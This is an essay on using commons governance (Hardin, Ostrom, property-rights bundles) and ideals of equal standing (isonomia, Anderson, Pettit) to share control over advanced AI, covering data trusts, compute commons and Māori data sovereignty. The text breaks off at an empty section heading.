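# Commons and equal standing as models for sharing control over advanced AI

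## Commons, equal standing and the concentration of power

A commons is a resource that a defined community governs under rules its members help to make. People have equal standing when the same rules bind and protect them all and no one depends on another's favour. Villagers in many countries have run pastures, fisheries and irrigation channels as commons for centuries, and Greek writers of the fifth century BC had a word, isonomia, for equality under law and in political rights. In recent years some authors in law, economics and political theory have used one idea or the other to design ways of sharing control over advanced AI.

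Few people control advanced AI now. A handful of companies train frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and a few governments can regulate those companies, buy from them or command them. Some proposals to spread control call for sharing compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Others call for sharing the models themselves, the profits, or the decisions about what to build and who may use it.

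### How AI could concentrate power

Power is concentrated when one actor or a few can decide matters for everyone else without effective checks. Many countries and industries already show some degree of this. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs try to define the worst degree. They take power, roughly as the sociologist Max Weber did, to be an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. On their definition, concentration through AI is extreme when three conditions are met: AI lets a single actor or small group acquire the power, the actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grows very rich from a popular model meets only the first condition. A government that crushes its opposition with AI surveillance has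 also disempowered people, but its rule is not entrenched if a rebellion or a split in the army could still bring it down.

An actor can acquire such power through software or hardware. One laboratory may build a software lead over its rivals slowly, or quickly if its AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. A few companies already dominate AI hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI compute. They add that wide access would not prevent another route to such power, in which a developer sells its systems to everybody and still captures almost all of the economic gain.

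*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, instead divides the danger into power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference, which means damage to people's ability to understand events and act together. In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize an existing institution, for instance in a coup by whoever commands an army's AI systems. Economic forces work more slowly. If AI companies paid most of a state's taxes, its government would have less reason to look after citizens whose work it no longer needed. Epistemic interference can happen without a plan. An AI adviser that millions of people consult can favour the interests of the company that trained it because nobody took care to prevent this. These dynamics reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence and control of information can hide a power grab until it is over.

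Much of this rests on an argument about labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone who runs something that large needs the people in it to be at least willing to work, and rulers have likewise needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Strikes, resignations and refusals to fire on a crowd act as checks whether or not a constitution provides for them. If AI systems do the work, those checks disappear, and a leader also no longer needs a coalition of generals or senior executives. Stead and Hobbs count both changes among the mechanisms of entrenchment.

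The hardware figures are measurements, but most of the rest is forecast, and 80,000 Hours also gives reasons the forecast may be wrong. Competition may keep several developers level with each other. Existing institutions may adapt in time, and people who hold power today, including voters, have strong motives to defend it. Some concentration might even reduce other dangers, since a sole developer would not have to compromise on safety to beat a rival. For anyone designing institutions, the most important difficulty is that guarding against one group can empower another. Stricter government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Whoever receives control therefore needs checks too, and scholars of the commons have spent decades studying how groups build such checks without a single owner or ruler.

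### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

The best-known argument against shared control of a resource is that sharing ends in ruin. The biologist Garrett Hardin made this argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of a pasture open to all. Hardin gave no real figures, but invented ones can show how the argument works.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra animal is worth 100 to its owner, but it eats and tramples grass worth 300, a loss the ten herders share equally at 30 each. The owner therefore comes out 70 ahead, and every other herder has the same incentive to add an animal. If all ten do, each gains 100 but loses 30 for each of the ten new animals, so each ends up 200 worse off.

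A herder who holds back while the other nine each add an animal loses 270 instead of 200. Each herder therefore does better by adding an animal whatever the others do, even though they all end up worse off when everyone adds one. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. In general, suppose there are *n* herders, and an extra animal brings its owner *b* but causes a total loss of *c* that all the herders share equally. A self-interested herder adds the animal whenever *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, while the group loses whenever *c* is greater than *b*. Both conditions hold when *c* lies between *b* and *nb*. With ten herders and a benefit of 100, that means any loss between 100 and 1,000, and the range widens as the group grows.

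Hardin's article was about population growth and concluded that governments must limit births, but it is remembered for its example of a shared pasture and for two remedies, dividing the resource into private property or having the state regulate its use. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, point out that this pair of options rests on a confusion, because Hardin described open access and called it a commons. Under open access, anyone may use the resource without limit, whereas a commons is shared by a community that sets the terms of use and can keep outsiders away. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, add that Hardin's herders hardly talk to one another and care only for their own immediate gain.

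The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on the commons, tested these assumptions in the laboratory and in the field. In one series of experiments with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker, eight participants divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared pool whose return depended on what everyone put in. Game theory predicted that they would put 64 tokens into the pool, eight each, although they would have earned considerably more with a total of 36. Participants who could not communicate put in even more than predicted. In later experiments, people could talk face to face between rounds. Standard theory predicts that such talk will make no difference, because nothing compels anyone to keep a promise, yet these groups came close to the most profitable level of use. Hardin's prediction therefore holds for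 anonymous people who cannot talk to each other, but fails when they can.

Field research supported the same conclusion. Ostrom's group at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources to find those with comparable information. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much, and 11 had no organisation. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. These successes were hard to explain, because making rules and watching for cheats take effort but benefit everyone, including those who did not help. People who cannot solve the problem of the pasture should not be able to solve these problems either. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, call them second- and third-level dilemmas. Ostrom's explanation was that real people respond to trust, reputation and the habit of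 returning favours, all of which grow where people meet often.

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that successful groups had in common and found none. What they shared was more general. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) Ostrom set out eight design principles, features of shared-resource institutions that had lasted and that the failures lacked:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
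2. The rules fit local conditions, and what members contribute matches what they receive.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. The users, or monitors who answer to them, keep watch on the resource and on its use.
5. A first breach brings a light penalty, and repeated breaches bring heavier ones.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects the members' right to make their own rules.
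8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small bodies work within larger ones.

Two historical cases show why the list includes the attitude of governments. In the 1950s, fishing unions on the coasts of the United States tried to limit entry and catches, and the Justice Department prosecuted them under antitrust law. Governments in many developing countries took over forests and waters that local users had managed, and the users' rules often lost their legal force. These governments frequently lacked the staff and money to keep anyone out, so public ownership did not give the public control, and commons that had worked became open to anyone in practice.

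The principles have held up fairly well. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed over 100 studies that had assessed them and found that about two thirds supported them. But the principles describe arrangements that lasted, and Ostrom did not offer them as a recipe. Hess and Ostrom stress that the principles come from small, homogeneous systems, and leave open whether they apply to large and complex ones. This is a serious limit for AI, because the millions of people who depend on a frontier model don't know each other as the fishers of one bay do.

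### From pastures to knowledge

A pasture and a mathematical theorem can both belong to a community, but only the pasture wears out with use. Economists classify goods by rivalry (whether one person's use leaves less for others) and excludability (how hard it is to keep people out). Combining the two gives four kinds of goods.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
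|---|---|---|
| **Costly to exclude people** | Common-pool resources: irrigation systems, fisheries, libraries | Public goods: sunsets, useful knowledge |
| **Easy to exclude people** | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers | Toll or club goods: journal subscriptions, day-care centres |

A common-pool resource is hard to exclude people from, and one person's use of it leaves less for others. Both properties are matters of degree, and neither depends on who owns the resource, which may belong to a state, a company, a village or nobody. Technology can move a good from one category to another. Most people couldn't reach fish in the deep sea until large trawlers arrived, and a publisher that licenses a journal online can cut off a library that once owned paper copies.

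Hess and Ostrom extended the study of commons to knowledge by dividing knowledge into parts. Levine, a contributor to their book, lists these as ideas; artifacts, such as articles, maps and databases; and facilities, such as libraries, computers and laboratories. Ideas are public goods. Thomas Jefferson observed that a person who shares an idea has no less of it afterward. By contrast, a laboratory has a limited number of benches, and a computer running one job has less capacity for others.

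In a knowledge commons, people may produce too little knowledge because they cannot recover the cost, or owners may restrict access to what already exists. The legal scholar Michael Heller used the term "anticommons" for a resource over which so many people hold rights that nobody can make good use of it, and scholars have applied the idea to patents in biomedical research. Overuse, which ruins a pasture open to everyone, is seldom a danger to knowledge, because letting everyone read a paper generally does no harm and often does a great deal of good.

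Knowledge still needs governing even when it is free for all to use, because producing it takes scarce resources, and people have to pay for it, store it, check it and decide who gets the credit. Frischmann and colleagues mention research groups that study rare diseases, whose members must divide grant money and authorship, protect patients' privacy, deal with drug companies, and discourage one another from hoarding access to the few patients there are.

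AI mixes both kinds of resource, so Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts possible AI commons into five layers, from data to energy. It also restates Ostrom's principles for AI. Monitoring, for example, becomes auditing where data came from, how models behave, and how much compute and energy they use. In this account, collective choice is the principle that most sharply separates a commons from a company, where the owners set the rules, and from a regulator's domain, where the rules come from statute.

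### The five rights

To say that a community "owns" a resource leaves open what its members may do. Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, divided ownership into five rights, which they worked out from fisheries:

- Access is the right to enter the resource.
- Withdrawal is the right to take something from it, such as fish or water.
- Management is the right to regulate how people use the resource and to improve it.
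- Exclusion is the right to decide who has access and how that access may pass to others.
- Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

Access and withdrawal rights let a person use the resource under existing rules. Management, exclusion and alienation rights let a person help make the rules or transfer that authority to others. Schlager and Ostrom regard this distinction as crucial, because someone who only uses a resource can lose that use when others change the rules. The five rights can be held in many combinations, but in fisheries a person who holds one of them usually also holds those listed before it in the table.

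| Position | Access and withdrawal | Management | Exclusion | Alienation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | Yes | No | No | No | Holders of salmon permits in Alaska |
| Claimant | Yes | Yes | No | No | Net fishers of Jambudwip, India |
| Proprietor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fishing cooperative of the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon, Turkey |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lobster fishers of Ascension Bay, Mexico |

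The Alaskan case shows that a valuable right may give its holder little control. Permit holders can sell their permits much like property, but the legislature designed the system, a commission decides how many permits exist, and the fishers take no part in those decisions. At Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal occupied only in the fishing season, the crews themselves decided that nobody may set a net directly in front of or behind another crew's, but they cannot stop newcomers from arriving. The Turkish cooperative can exclude outsiders. Its members must have lived in one of three nearby villages for at least six months and have no income from wages, and they patrol the lagoon's boundary to chase off intruders. However, they lease the lagoon from the state and cannot sell their authority over it. Members of the Mexican cooperative hold individual plots of sea floor and sell them to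 one another.

Alienation is the easiest of the rights to misread. A group that admits more members is using its right of exclusion to change who belongs, not alienating anything. Ostrom later used the word more widely, for the sale or lease of any of the other four rights, and this wider sense is often the useful one in discussions of AI. Economists have tended to treat alienation as the mark of genuine property, reasoning that a resource people can sell will pass to whoever values it most. But Schlager and Ostrom found that proprietors, who cannot sell, also often invest in a resource for the long term. The right to sell is also a risk for a plan to spread power, because a community that can sell its control may sell it to the very actor the plan was meant to protect it from.

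Most people who deal with AI companies today are authorised users. A chatbot subscriber can enter the service (access) and obtain its answers (withdrawal). The company decides what the model will do (management), who may subscribe and on what terms (exclusion), and whether to sell the business (alienation). A cheaper or free subscription would give many more people the first two rights, but the company would keep the other three.

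### Isonomia and its modern relatives

A commons can meet all eight design principles and still treat people badly. Schlager and Ostrom illustrate the right of exclusion with fishers who open their fishing ground only to males above a certain age from a particular community. Under Ostrom's third principle, most of the people affected by the rules have a say in them, but not necessarily an equal one. Hess and Ostrom note that a modern private corporation is also a common-property regime. Its shareholders own it jointly and keep others out. Judging whether such a body spreads power or merely moves it requires a view of how people should stand towards each other, and isonomia is one of the oldest names for such a view.

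The classic passage is section 80 of the third book of Herodotus's *Histories*. Seven Persian nobles have killed a usurper and debate what form of government should follow. Otanes argues against monarchy because a king can do as he likes and answer to nobody, and such a man overturns ancestral customs, violates women and kills people without trial. The rule of the many, Otanes says, has the finest of all names, isonomia. It fills offices by lot, makes officials account for what they have done, and brings all deliberation before the community. Each device removes something a monarch relies on. When offices are filled by lot, no patron can hand out posts, and officials who must account for their actions cannot treat power as their own.

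Otanes lost the argument, and Darius became king. Herodotus says that Otanes wished neither to rule nor to be ruled, so he gave up any claim to the throne on condition that no one would rule him or his descendants. According to Herodotus, his family alone among the Persians remained free, though it obeyed Persian law. Herodotus also reports that some Greeks did not believe the debate had taken place, so the passage is better evidence of Greek political thought than of Persian history.

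The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), treated isonomia as the ancestor of the rule of law. English writers borrowed the word around 1600 for the idea that the same laws apply to everyone, and phrases such as "equality before the law" later replaced it. Hayek held that the ideal was older than democracy and led to the demand for an equal part in government. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, in *On Revolution* (1963), instead took isonomia to mean a condition of no-rule, in which citizens lived together without a division into rulers and ruled. She held that people are not equal by nature and that the city made them equal, but only as citizens and in each other's company.

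In Herodotus, Otanes complains about lawless treatment, which supports Hayek's reading, but his remedies concern who holds office and who deliberates, which supports Arendt's. An expert regulator who applied one clear set of rules to every AI company and every user would mostly satisfy Hayek's version. It would fall short of Arendt's, because most people would still live under rules that others had made. Both versions also face the problem of deciding who counts as an equal. Athens excluded women, enslaved people and resident foreigners from selection by lot, audits and open debate.

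Aristotle claimed that a good citizen must know both how to rule and how to be ruled, which is close to the participatory reading. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* builds on that claim. It holds that the core of democracy is members of a community having "an equal say" in how they conduct their life together. It argues that AI, because it will affect everyone, calls for bodies in which lay people share decisions with officials. This goes beyond elections and consultation because lay people would hold part of the authority to decide.

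Elizabeth Anderson has worked out what equal standing involves beyond voting. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she attacked the then common view that justice consists in compensating people for bad luck. She objected that such compensation can itself insult people if officials must first certify that they are untalented or unattractive. She argued that the point of equality is to end oppression and create a society in which people meet as equals, a view known as relational equality. On this view, the distribution of goods matters chiefly through its effect on relations between people. Everyone needs enough income, education and health to take part as a citizen, and inequality beyond that level is objectionable when it lets some people command or look down on others. In *Private Government* (2017), Anderson applied the argument to the workplace, where employers often hold a kind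 of authority over employees that they would never accept from a state.

Philip Pettit argues against the familiar view that a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with what they do. His counterexample is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave still lives at the master's mercy, a condition Pettit calls domination. It means being subject to a power that can interfere in one's life at will, whether or not it does. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's three-part test, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere, can do so with impunity and at will, and can do so in choices that the other is in a position to make. Freedom as non-domination therefore needs what Pettit calls antipower, some means by which the weaker party can hold the stronger to account.

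Conversely, interference can occur without domination. Someone who drinks too much may thank a friend for locking up the bottles, because the lock serves the drinker's own purpose. Members of a fishing cooperative are in a similar position when they pay a fine under a rule that they made and can change. A commons has many limits, monitors and penalties, but its members can still have equal standing, with no master over them, provided that they have a real say in the rules.

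Defenders of the familiar view, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that it can explain the slave's case without a new kind of freedom. They argue that a slave who must keep the master in good humour is already less free, because the slave cannot defy the master and then carry on undisturbed. On their account, the loss of freedom is proportional to the likelihood of interference. When that likelihood is close to zero, Carter and Kramer see almost no loss, while Pettit sees a person who happens to be safe but is still at another's mercy. On Pettit's view, an AI company's good record cannot settle whether its power is acceptable, because that depends on what would happen if the company changed its mind.

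Hamilton applies the test to the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts. In one example, a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window, because targeted advertisements on other devices might give the surprise away. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he has no say over. The example is mild because the shopper has an easy way out, but the worry grows as people depend more on a system. A firm whose products rely on one company's model has much more to lose than the shopper if that company withdraws access, and would find it harder to get round the decision.

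### Equal treatment, equal shares and an equal say

People who call for equality in the control of AI may want equal treatment under rules, so that the same terms apply to like cases; equal shares of the resource or the money it earns; or an equal say in decisions. Speeches often combine these demands, but each can be met without the others, as the example of a village with 100 households on a single irrigation channel can show.

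Suppose first that a landlord owns the channel, sells water at one posted price, and applies the same penalty to every late payer. The landlord treats all households equally, but their shares are unequal because the richest buys ten times as much water as the poorest. The landlord alone sets the price.

The landlord could give every household the same hours of water each week, but let relatives who steal water off with a warning and have other thieves flogged. The households would then have equal shares of water, but they would not be treated equally and none of them would have a vote.

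In the final case, the landlord leaves and the households govern the channel by assembly, with one vote each. The 60 upstream households vote to let themselves draw water on any day, limit the 40 downstream households to Sundays, and charge downstream offenders double fines. Every household had an equal say, but the result denies the minority both equal shares and equal treatment.

Proposals about AI have the same gaps. Requiring a company to charge all customers the same price for a model ensures equal treatment but gives them no say in how the company trains it. If a government granted every citizen an equal share of compute, it could cancel the grant the next year. A vote on a company's board does not ensure that the majority will treat those it outvotes fairly.

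Equal standing includes equal treatment, since the same rules must bind and protect everyone. It also requires some say in decisions, or at least a reliable way to challenge them, because otherwise people depend on the goodwill of whoever makes the rules. On Anderson's view, it doesn't require equal shares, so two people with unequal incomes can still stand as equals. Poverty undermines their standing if it forces one to beg from the other, and wealth does so if it lets one buy the rules under which both live. If AI sends most income to a few owners, as 80,000 Hours fears it may, the size of people's shares affects their standing, which matters even to someone who sees nothing wrong with inequality itself.

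In terms of the five rights, equal treatment concerns the conditions on which people get access and withdrawal, and equal shares determine how much each person may withdraw. An equal say concerns management and exclusion. A proposal can therefore offer much of one kind of equality and none of another, so it helps to ask which rights each proposal would transfer.

Most proposals for sharing control over AI draw on only one of the two traditions. Garrido-Merchán, for example, works with Ostrom's categories, and Hamilton with Pettit's. Few writers on AI use the word isonomia, and those who want roughly what Otanes wanted speak instead of the rule of law, accountability, participation or non-domination. Because the traditions are kept apart, someone who carefully designs the boundaries and monitoring of an AI commons can forget the people outside it, who may have to live with what the members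 build. Demands for accountability from AI companies can likewise leave out who will do the monitoring, who will pay for it, and what happens after the first breach of the rules. Fishers and irrigators had to answer these questions before anything else would work.

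## Which parts of advanced AI can be held in common

Advanced AI is harder to pin down than a fishery, where members of a cooperative can see the water they govern and count the boats on it. It consists of trained models, chips, electricity, test questions, and the text and recordings that developers train on. These parts have different owners and respond differently to sharing. To organize them, Garrido-Merchán published a taxonomy in June 2026 that crosses five layers of AI (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with Ostrom's eight design principles, which gives a grid of forty cells. The cell for data and monitoring, for instance, covers the ways a community can check how people use a shared dataset.

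Garrido-Merchán took both dimensions of the grid from existing theory and worked out the details by going back and forth between that theory and published accounts of real institutions. The grid covers only institutions whose communities make their own rules, so it excludes a free chatbot, however many people use it. Most institutions fill several cells, so each gets a profile, with notes on its openness, legal form, who receives the gains and whether it accounts for its energy use.

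### What sharing uses up

A layer qualifies for the taxonomy if careless use or neglect leaves less of something for others. Garrido-Merchán argues that all five layers meet this test, but they differ in what runs out and in how easily people can be excluded. In the table, "weights" means the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model.

| Layer | What use or neglect depletes | Who can be kept out | What a community would have to maintain |
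|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Storage, contributors' consent, and the labour of cleaning and documenting; the contents copy freely | Anyone, until a copy gets out | Records of origin and consent, quality checks, defence of the licence |
| Compute | Processor time | Anyone, since the operator can meter use and refuse it | Hardware, power supply, rules for allocating time |
| Models | Nothing, once the weights are public | Anyone while the developer keeps the weights; almost nobody after release | Documentation, new versions, information about the training |
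| Knowledge and evaluation | Test questions that models have trained on, and maintainers' time | Almost nobody, since tests and software tools are useful because they are public | Fresh questions, working software |
| Energy | Electricity, cooling water, room on the grid | New data centres, if the grid operator refuses to connect them | Measurement of consumption, rules on siting and timing |

Compute is scarce, and it is easy to control because large data centres are hard to hide, processor time is easy to count, and few companies make the chips. In economists' classification of goods, frontier compute is therefore a private good. Weights, by contrast, can be copied without loss, and a developer who has published them cannot withdraw them. They are a club good behind a paid interface and a public good once published, so neither compute nor weights are a common-pool resource like a fishery.

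The parts of advanced AI are therefore different kinds of goods, and the communities that share them face different problems. Use does not deplete a published model, so its developers mainly have to find money for the next one. They cannot punish misuse by taking the model away. People who share a supercomputer can easily punish misuse by cutting off access, but they have to ration the machine, and whoever controls access has power over all the other users.

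Garrido-Merchán's test is also easier to pass than it seems. It covers only whether a resource can run out, not whether it is hard to keep people from using it. Almost anything that needs upkeep would pass, including a company's private software. A resource that passes needs someone to look after it, but the lessons of fisheries may not apply to it.

The closest match to Hardin's pasture is probably the benchmark, a shared set of questions that developers use to test their models. A developer who trains a model on the questions gets a better score, but everyone else loses a reliable measure. Energy is also a close match. The International Energy Agency, whose figures Garrido-Merchán uses, estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expects that share to roughly double by 2030. People who live near a data centre share a grid with it whether or not they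 use AI. Some operators delay flexible jobs until the grid has cleaner power, and Garrido-Merchán compares this to the rules that limit when members of a commons may use a resource. But the operator can set that schedule without asking the neighbours, which is not how rules are made in a commons.

### Ten types of institution, none strong on penalties

Garrido-Merchán places ten recurring types of institution in the grid. In the table below, "fit" stands for Ostrom's second principle (on local conditions and contributions), "recognition" for her seventh (on the government's respect for the group's rules) and "nesting" for her eighth (on small bodies within larger ones).

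| Type | Layers it pools | Who benefits | Principles it meets strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Data | Beneficiaries | Boundaries, recognition, dispute settlement |
| Data cooperative | Data | Members | Fit, collective choice, recognition |
| Open dataset commons | Data, knowledge | Public | Fit, boundaries, nesting |
| Indigenous data sovereignty | Data | Community | Collective choice, boundaries |
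| Federated learning consortium | Data, compute | Members | Boundaries, monitoring, collective choice |
| Public compute commons | Compute, energy | Public | Monitoring, recognition, nesting |
| Open-weight model collaboration | Compute, models, knowledge | Public | Boundaries, collective choice, monitoring |
| Knowledge and free-software commons | Knowledge | Public | Fit, nesting, monitoring |
| Energy cooperative | Energy, compute | Members and the grid | Collective choice, fit |
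| Public AI | All five | Public | Collective choice, recognition, nesting |

Six of the ten types are strong on collective choice and five on boundaries. Only the data trust is strong on settling disputes, and no type is strong on graduated penalties. A separate "maturity matrix" rates all forty cells on a four-point scale, with similar results. Data is the most evenly developed layer, and monitoring is well developed for compute and models. The weakest areas are energy and, across the layers, penalties.

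These ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own qualitative judgements, and some are generous. The table lists public AI as strong on collective choice, but the article elsewhere describes existing public programmes as still lacking it. The table also lists federated consortia as strong on this, although their members may only be able to accept or decline an objective set by a coordinator. Some entries seem to describe what a type could be at its best.

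Federated learning lets a consortium of hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its patient records on site. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which averages them. If one hospital sends corrupted changes, the consortium can expel it but has no milder penalty. Expulsion also deprives the other members of that hospital's contribution, so they have a reason to tolerate the corrupted changes. The long-lived groups Ostrom studied avoided this choice by starting with small fines. AI institutions could most easily copy them when sharing compute, because an operator can cut a user's allowance by a tenth for a first breach and by half for a second.

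Garrido-Merchán's main conclusion is that an AI commons lasts only if it covers several layers, because a company can regain control at any layer the community has left out. For example, a data cooperative that must rent processors from a large cloud company depends on that company, however well it governs its data. The argument about dependence is sound, but the claim that a commons must cover several layers to last is a prediction. The article compares what institutions do, not how long they survive, and most of its examples are only a few years old.

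### Trusts and cooperatives for data

Data has the most developed institutions because people were arguing over the control of personal data well before large AI models existed. In a data trust, people pool their rights over their data and hand them to a trustee who is legally required to act in their interest. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019 creating many such trusts with different terms, so that people could choose one and switch later. Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland modelled the data cooperative on the credit union. Members own the cooperative, which analyses their pooled data on their behalf, and they share its earnings.

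Members of a cooperative hold the rights of management and exclusion themselves and exercise them by voting. In a trust, the trustee holds both rights, and the beneficiaries may have no power except to leave. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), a theoretical design for a cooperative data trust built on Ostrom's principles, relies partly on this power to leave. A trust that kept breaking its promises would lose members, along with their data and its bargaining strength, until it dissolved.

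That threat is only as strong as the members' ability to take their data with them. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals the right to have their data erased and to move it elsewhere. But as Choksi, Huda and colleagues note in *Terms of Care* (2026), people cannot currently transfer either right to a trustee. The trustee therefore can't threaten to withdraw everyone's data from a company at once, which would give it the most leverage.

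*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) describes the trade-offs between ways of owning data. Individual ownership protects privacy but makes data hard to pool. Platform ownership allows scale but concentrates control, and open access gives people less reason to contribute. Few developers will pay or bargain for data they can copy, so a trust or cooperative needs to restrict access to its data even though use does not deplete it.

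Two large open datasets show what can happen when access is not restricted. Volunteers record speech in many languages for Common Voice, which releases the recordings into the public domain. Garrido-Merchán treats Common Voice as a governed commons, and its contributors agreed to take part, but for users it is close to open access. LAION-5B, a collection of images and captions, has been the subject of disputes over consent and harmful content.

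A group can also try to set terms by writing its own licence instead of founding a new body. Choksi and colleagues worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or impaired vision, each with a dataset of 400 photographs. The organisations had a reason to share their photographs, because image generators often portray disabled people badly and better training data could help. They also had reason to be cautious, because people have used image generators for abuses such as creating fake influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content. The researchers let each organisation adapt clauses from Creative Commons, a family of standard copyright licences, to say which uses it allowed, which sectors it ruled out and what respectful portrayal required. Writing the terms was manageable, but doubts remained about monitoring and enforcement, since a small charity can hardly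 inspect the training data of every company that downloads its pictures.

### Indigenous data governance

Trusts and cooperatives start from individuals' rights over their own data, while Indigenous data governance starts from the group, on the view that a people's language or family histories concern all of them, even when only one person is recorded. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll and colleagues, 2020) presents four principles that an international network of Indigenous data groups developed: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Sunawi's *CARE Principles* explains that Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have the right to govern its collection and use. People who work with the data should build respectful relationships and support self-determination, and Indigenous rights and wellbeing should come first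 at every stage.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote the *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* partly in reply to the open-data movement, under whose FAIR principles data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The alliance objects that FAIR encourages sharing while ignoring history and differences in power. A dataset can meet all four FAIR principles even if the people it describes never agreed to its release.

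The best-known example of this approach in AI is Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in the small town of Kaitaia, New Zealand. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) reports that it collected 310 hours of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, from 2,500 people in ten days, with the community's consent. It then bought processors at half price and trained its own speech model locally with open-source tools. Te Hiku also holds an archive of about 1,000 hours of speech by native speakers. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku built its own platform for this material because the terms of popular global platforms would have required it to sign over some rights. About 20 Māori radio stations now use the platform.

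The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, reports that contributors keep ownership of their recordings. A "kaitiakitanga licence", named after the Māori concept of guardianship, forbids using Te Hiku's tools for purposes such as discrimination. *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on Indigenous knowledge in academic writing, reports that Te Hiku turned down companies' offers to buy recordings. Te Hiku thus manages the data and decides who may use it. Its refusal to sell is a choice, whereas the Turkish lagoon cooperative cannot sell its authority.

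Other Māori groups are trying to turn principles into rules that software developers can follow. In late November 2026, Karaitiana Taiuru presented a specification with 80 requirements for designing AI systems, as Te Ao Māori News reported in *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026). The specification sorts data into three classes. AI systems may use *noa* data freely and *tapu* data only after consultation with its guardians. *Rāhui* data is too sacred to enter an AI system and must stay offline. The specification is at an early stage, and although it describes its requirements as mandatory, they bind only organisations that choose to adopt it.

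Encryption can stop outsiders who would ignore a licence from using a group's data, because they cannot read it without the key. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) describes Te Pā Tūwatawata, a network that encrypts whatever a group stores and leaves the keys with that group alone. Running such a network takes engineers and steady income, and community projects often get the money from outside the community. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) reports that researchers at the university used an unsolicited grant from Google to help build an artificial voice that speaks a regional Māori dialect. The grant came without restrictions, so Google gained no formal say in the project, but Google decides whether to give another grant.

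### What control over data gives over a model

Te Hiku controls its own model because it trained the model itself. A community has much less control when its data is used to train someone else's model. OpenAI trained its speech recognition system Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (2023) that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. That is more than four times what Te Hiku gathered in its ten-day campaign, but about 0.2% of Whisper's training audio.

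In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed that developers work with Māori on how their data could be used, and retrain Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, without that data. Another user replied that only OpenAI could retrain it, because OpenAI had published the models but not the dataset. As a workaround, this user suggested changing how Whisper predicts the language of a recording before transcribing it. Anyone running the model can set the probability of Māori to zero, so that it never transcribes speech as Māori. But this affects only the copy that person is running, and it removes nothing the model learned. A third user asked only which recordings OpenAI had used and how it had obtained them.

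Of the five rights, the Māori speakers on those recordings have only the ones over Whisper that everyone has, to download the model and use it. Control over data is worth most before training, especially when a developer can't find a substitute. Without its Māori recordings, Whisper would probably have been worse at Māori and about as good at English. A community that controls rare data can therefore bargain over what a model does with that community's language or images, but it gets very little say over the rest of the model.

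Even this bargaining power depends on the law. Magabala Books, an Aboriginal publisher in Australia, says Meta took 37 of its titles to train AI models without the authors' knowledge. Its chief executive, Lilly Brown, says the publisher has no power to stop this, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Indigenous creatives facing ‘double colonisation’ at the hands of AI* (2026). The Australian government has considered an opt-out rule, which would let companies use a work unless its creator objected. Brown argues that such a rule would put the burden of objecting on small organisations and on authors for whom English may be a third or fourth language. It would also conflict with the principle that Indigenous peoples must consent before anyone uses their cultural material.

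### Building AI or governing its use

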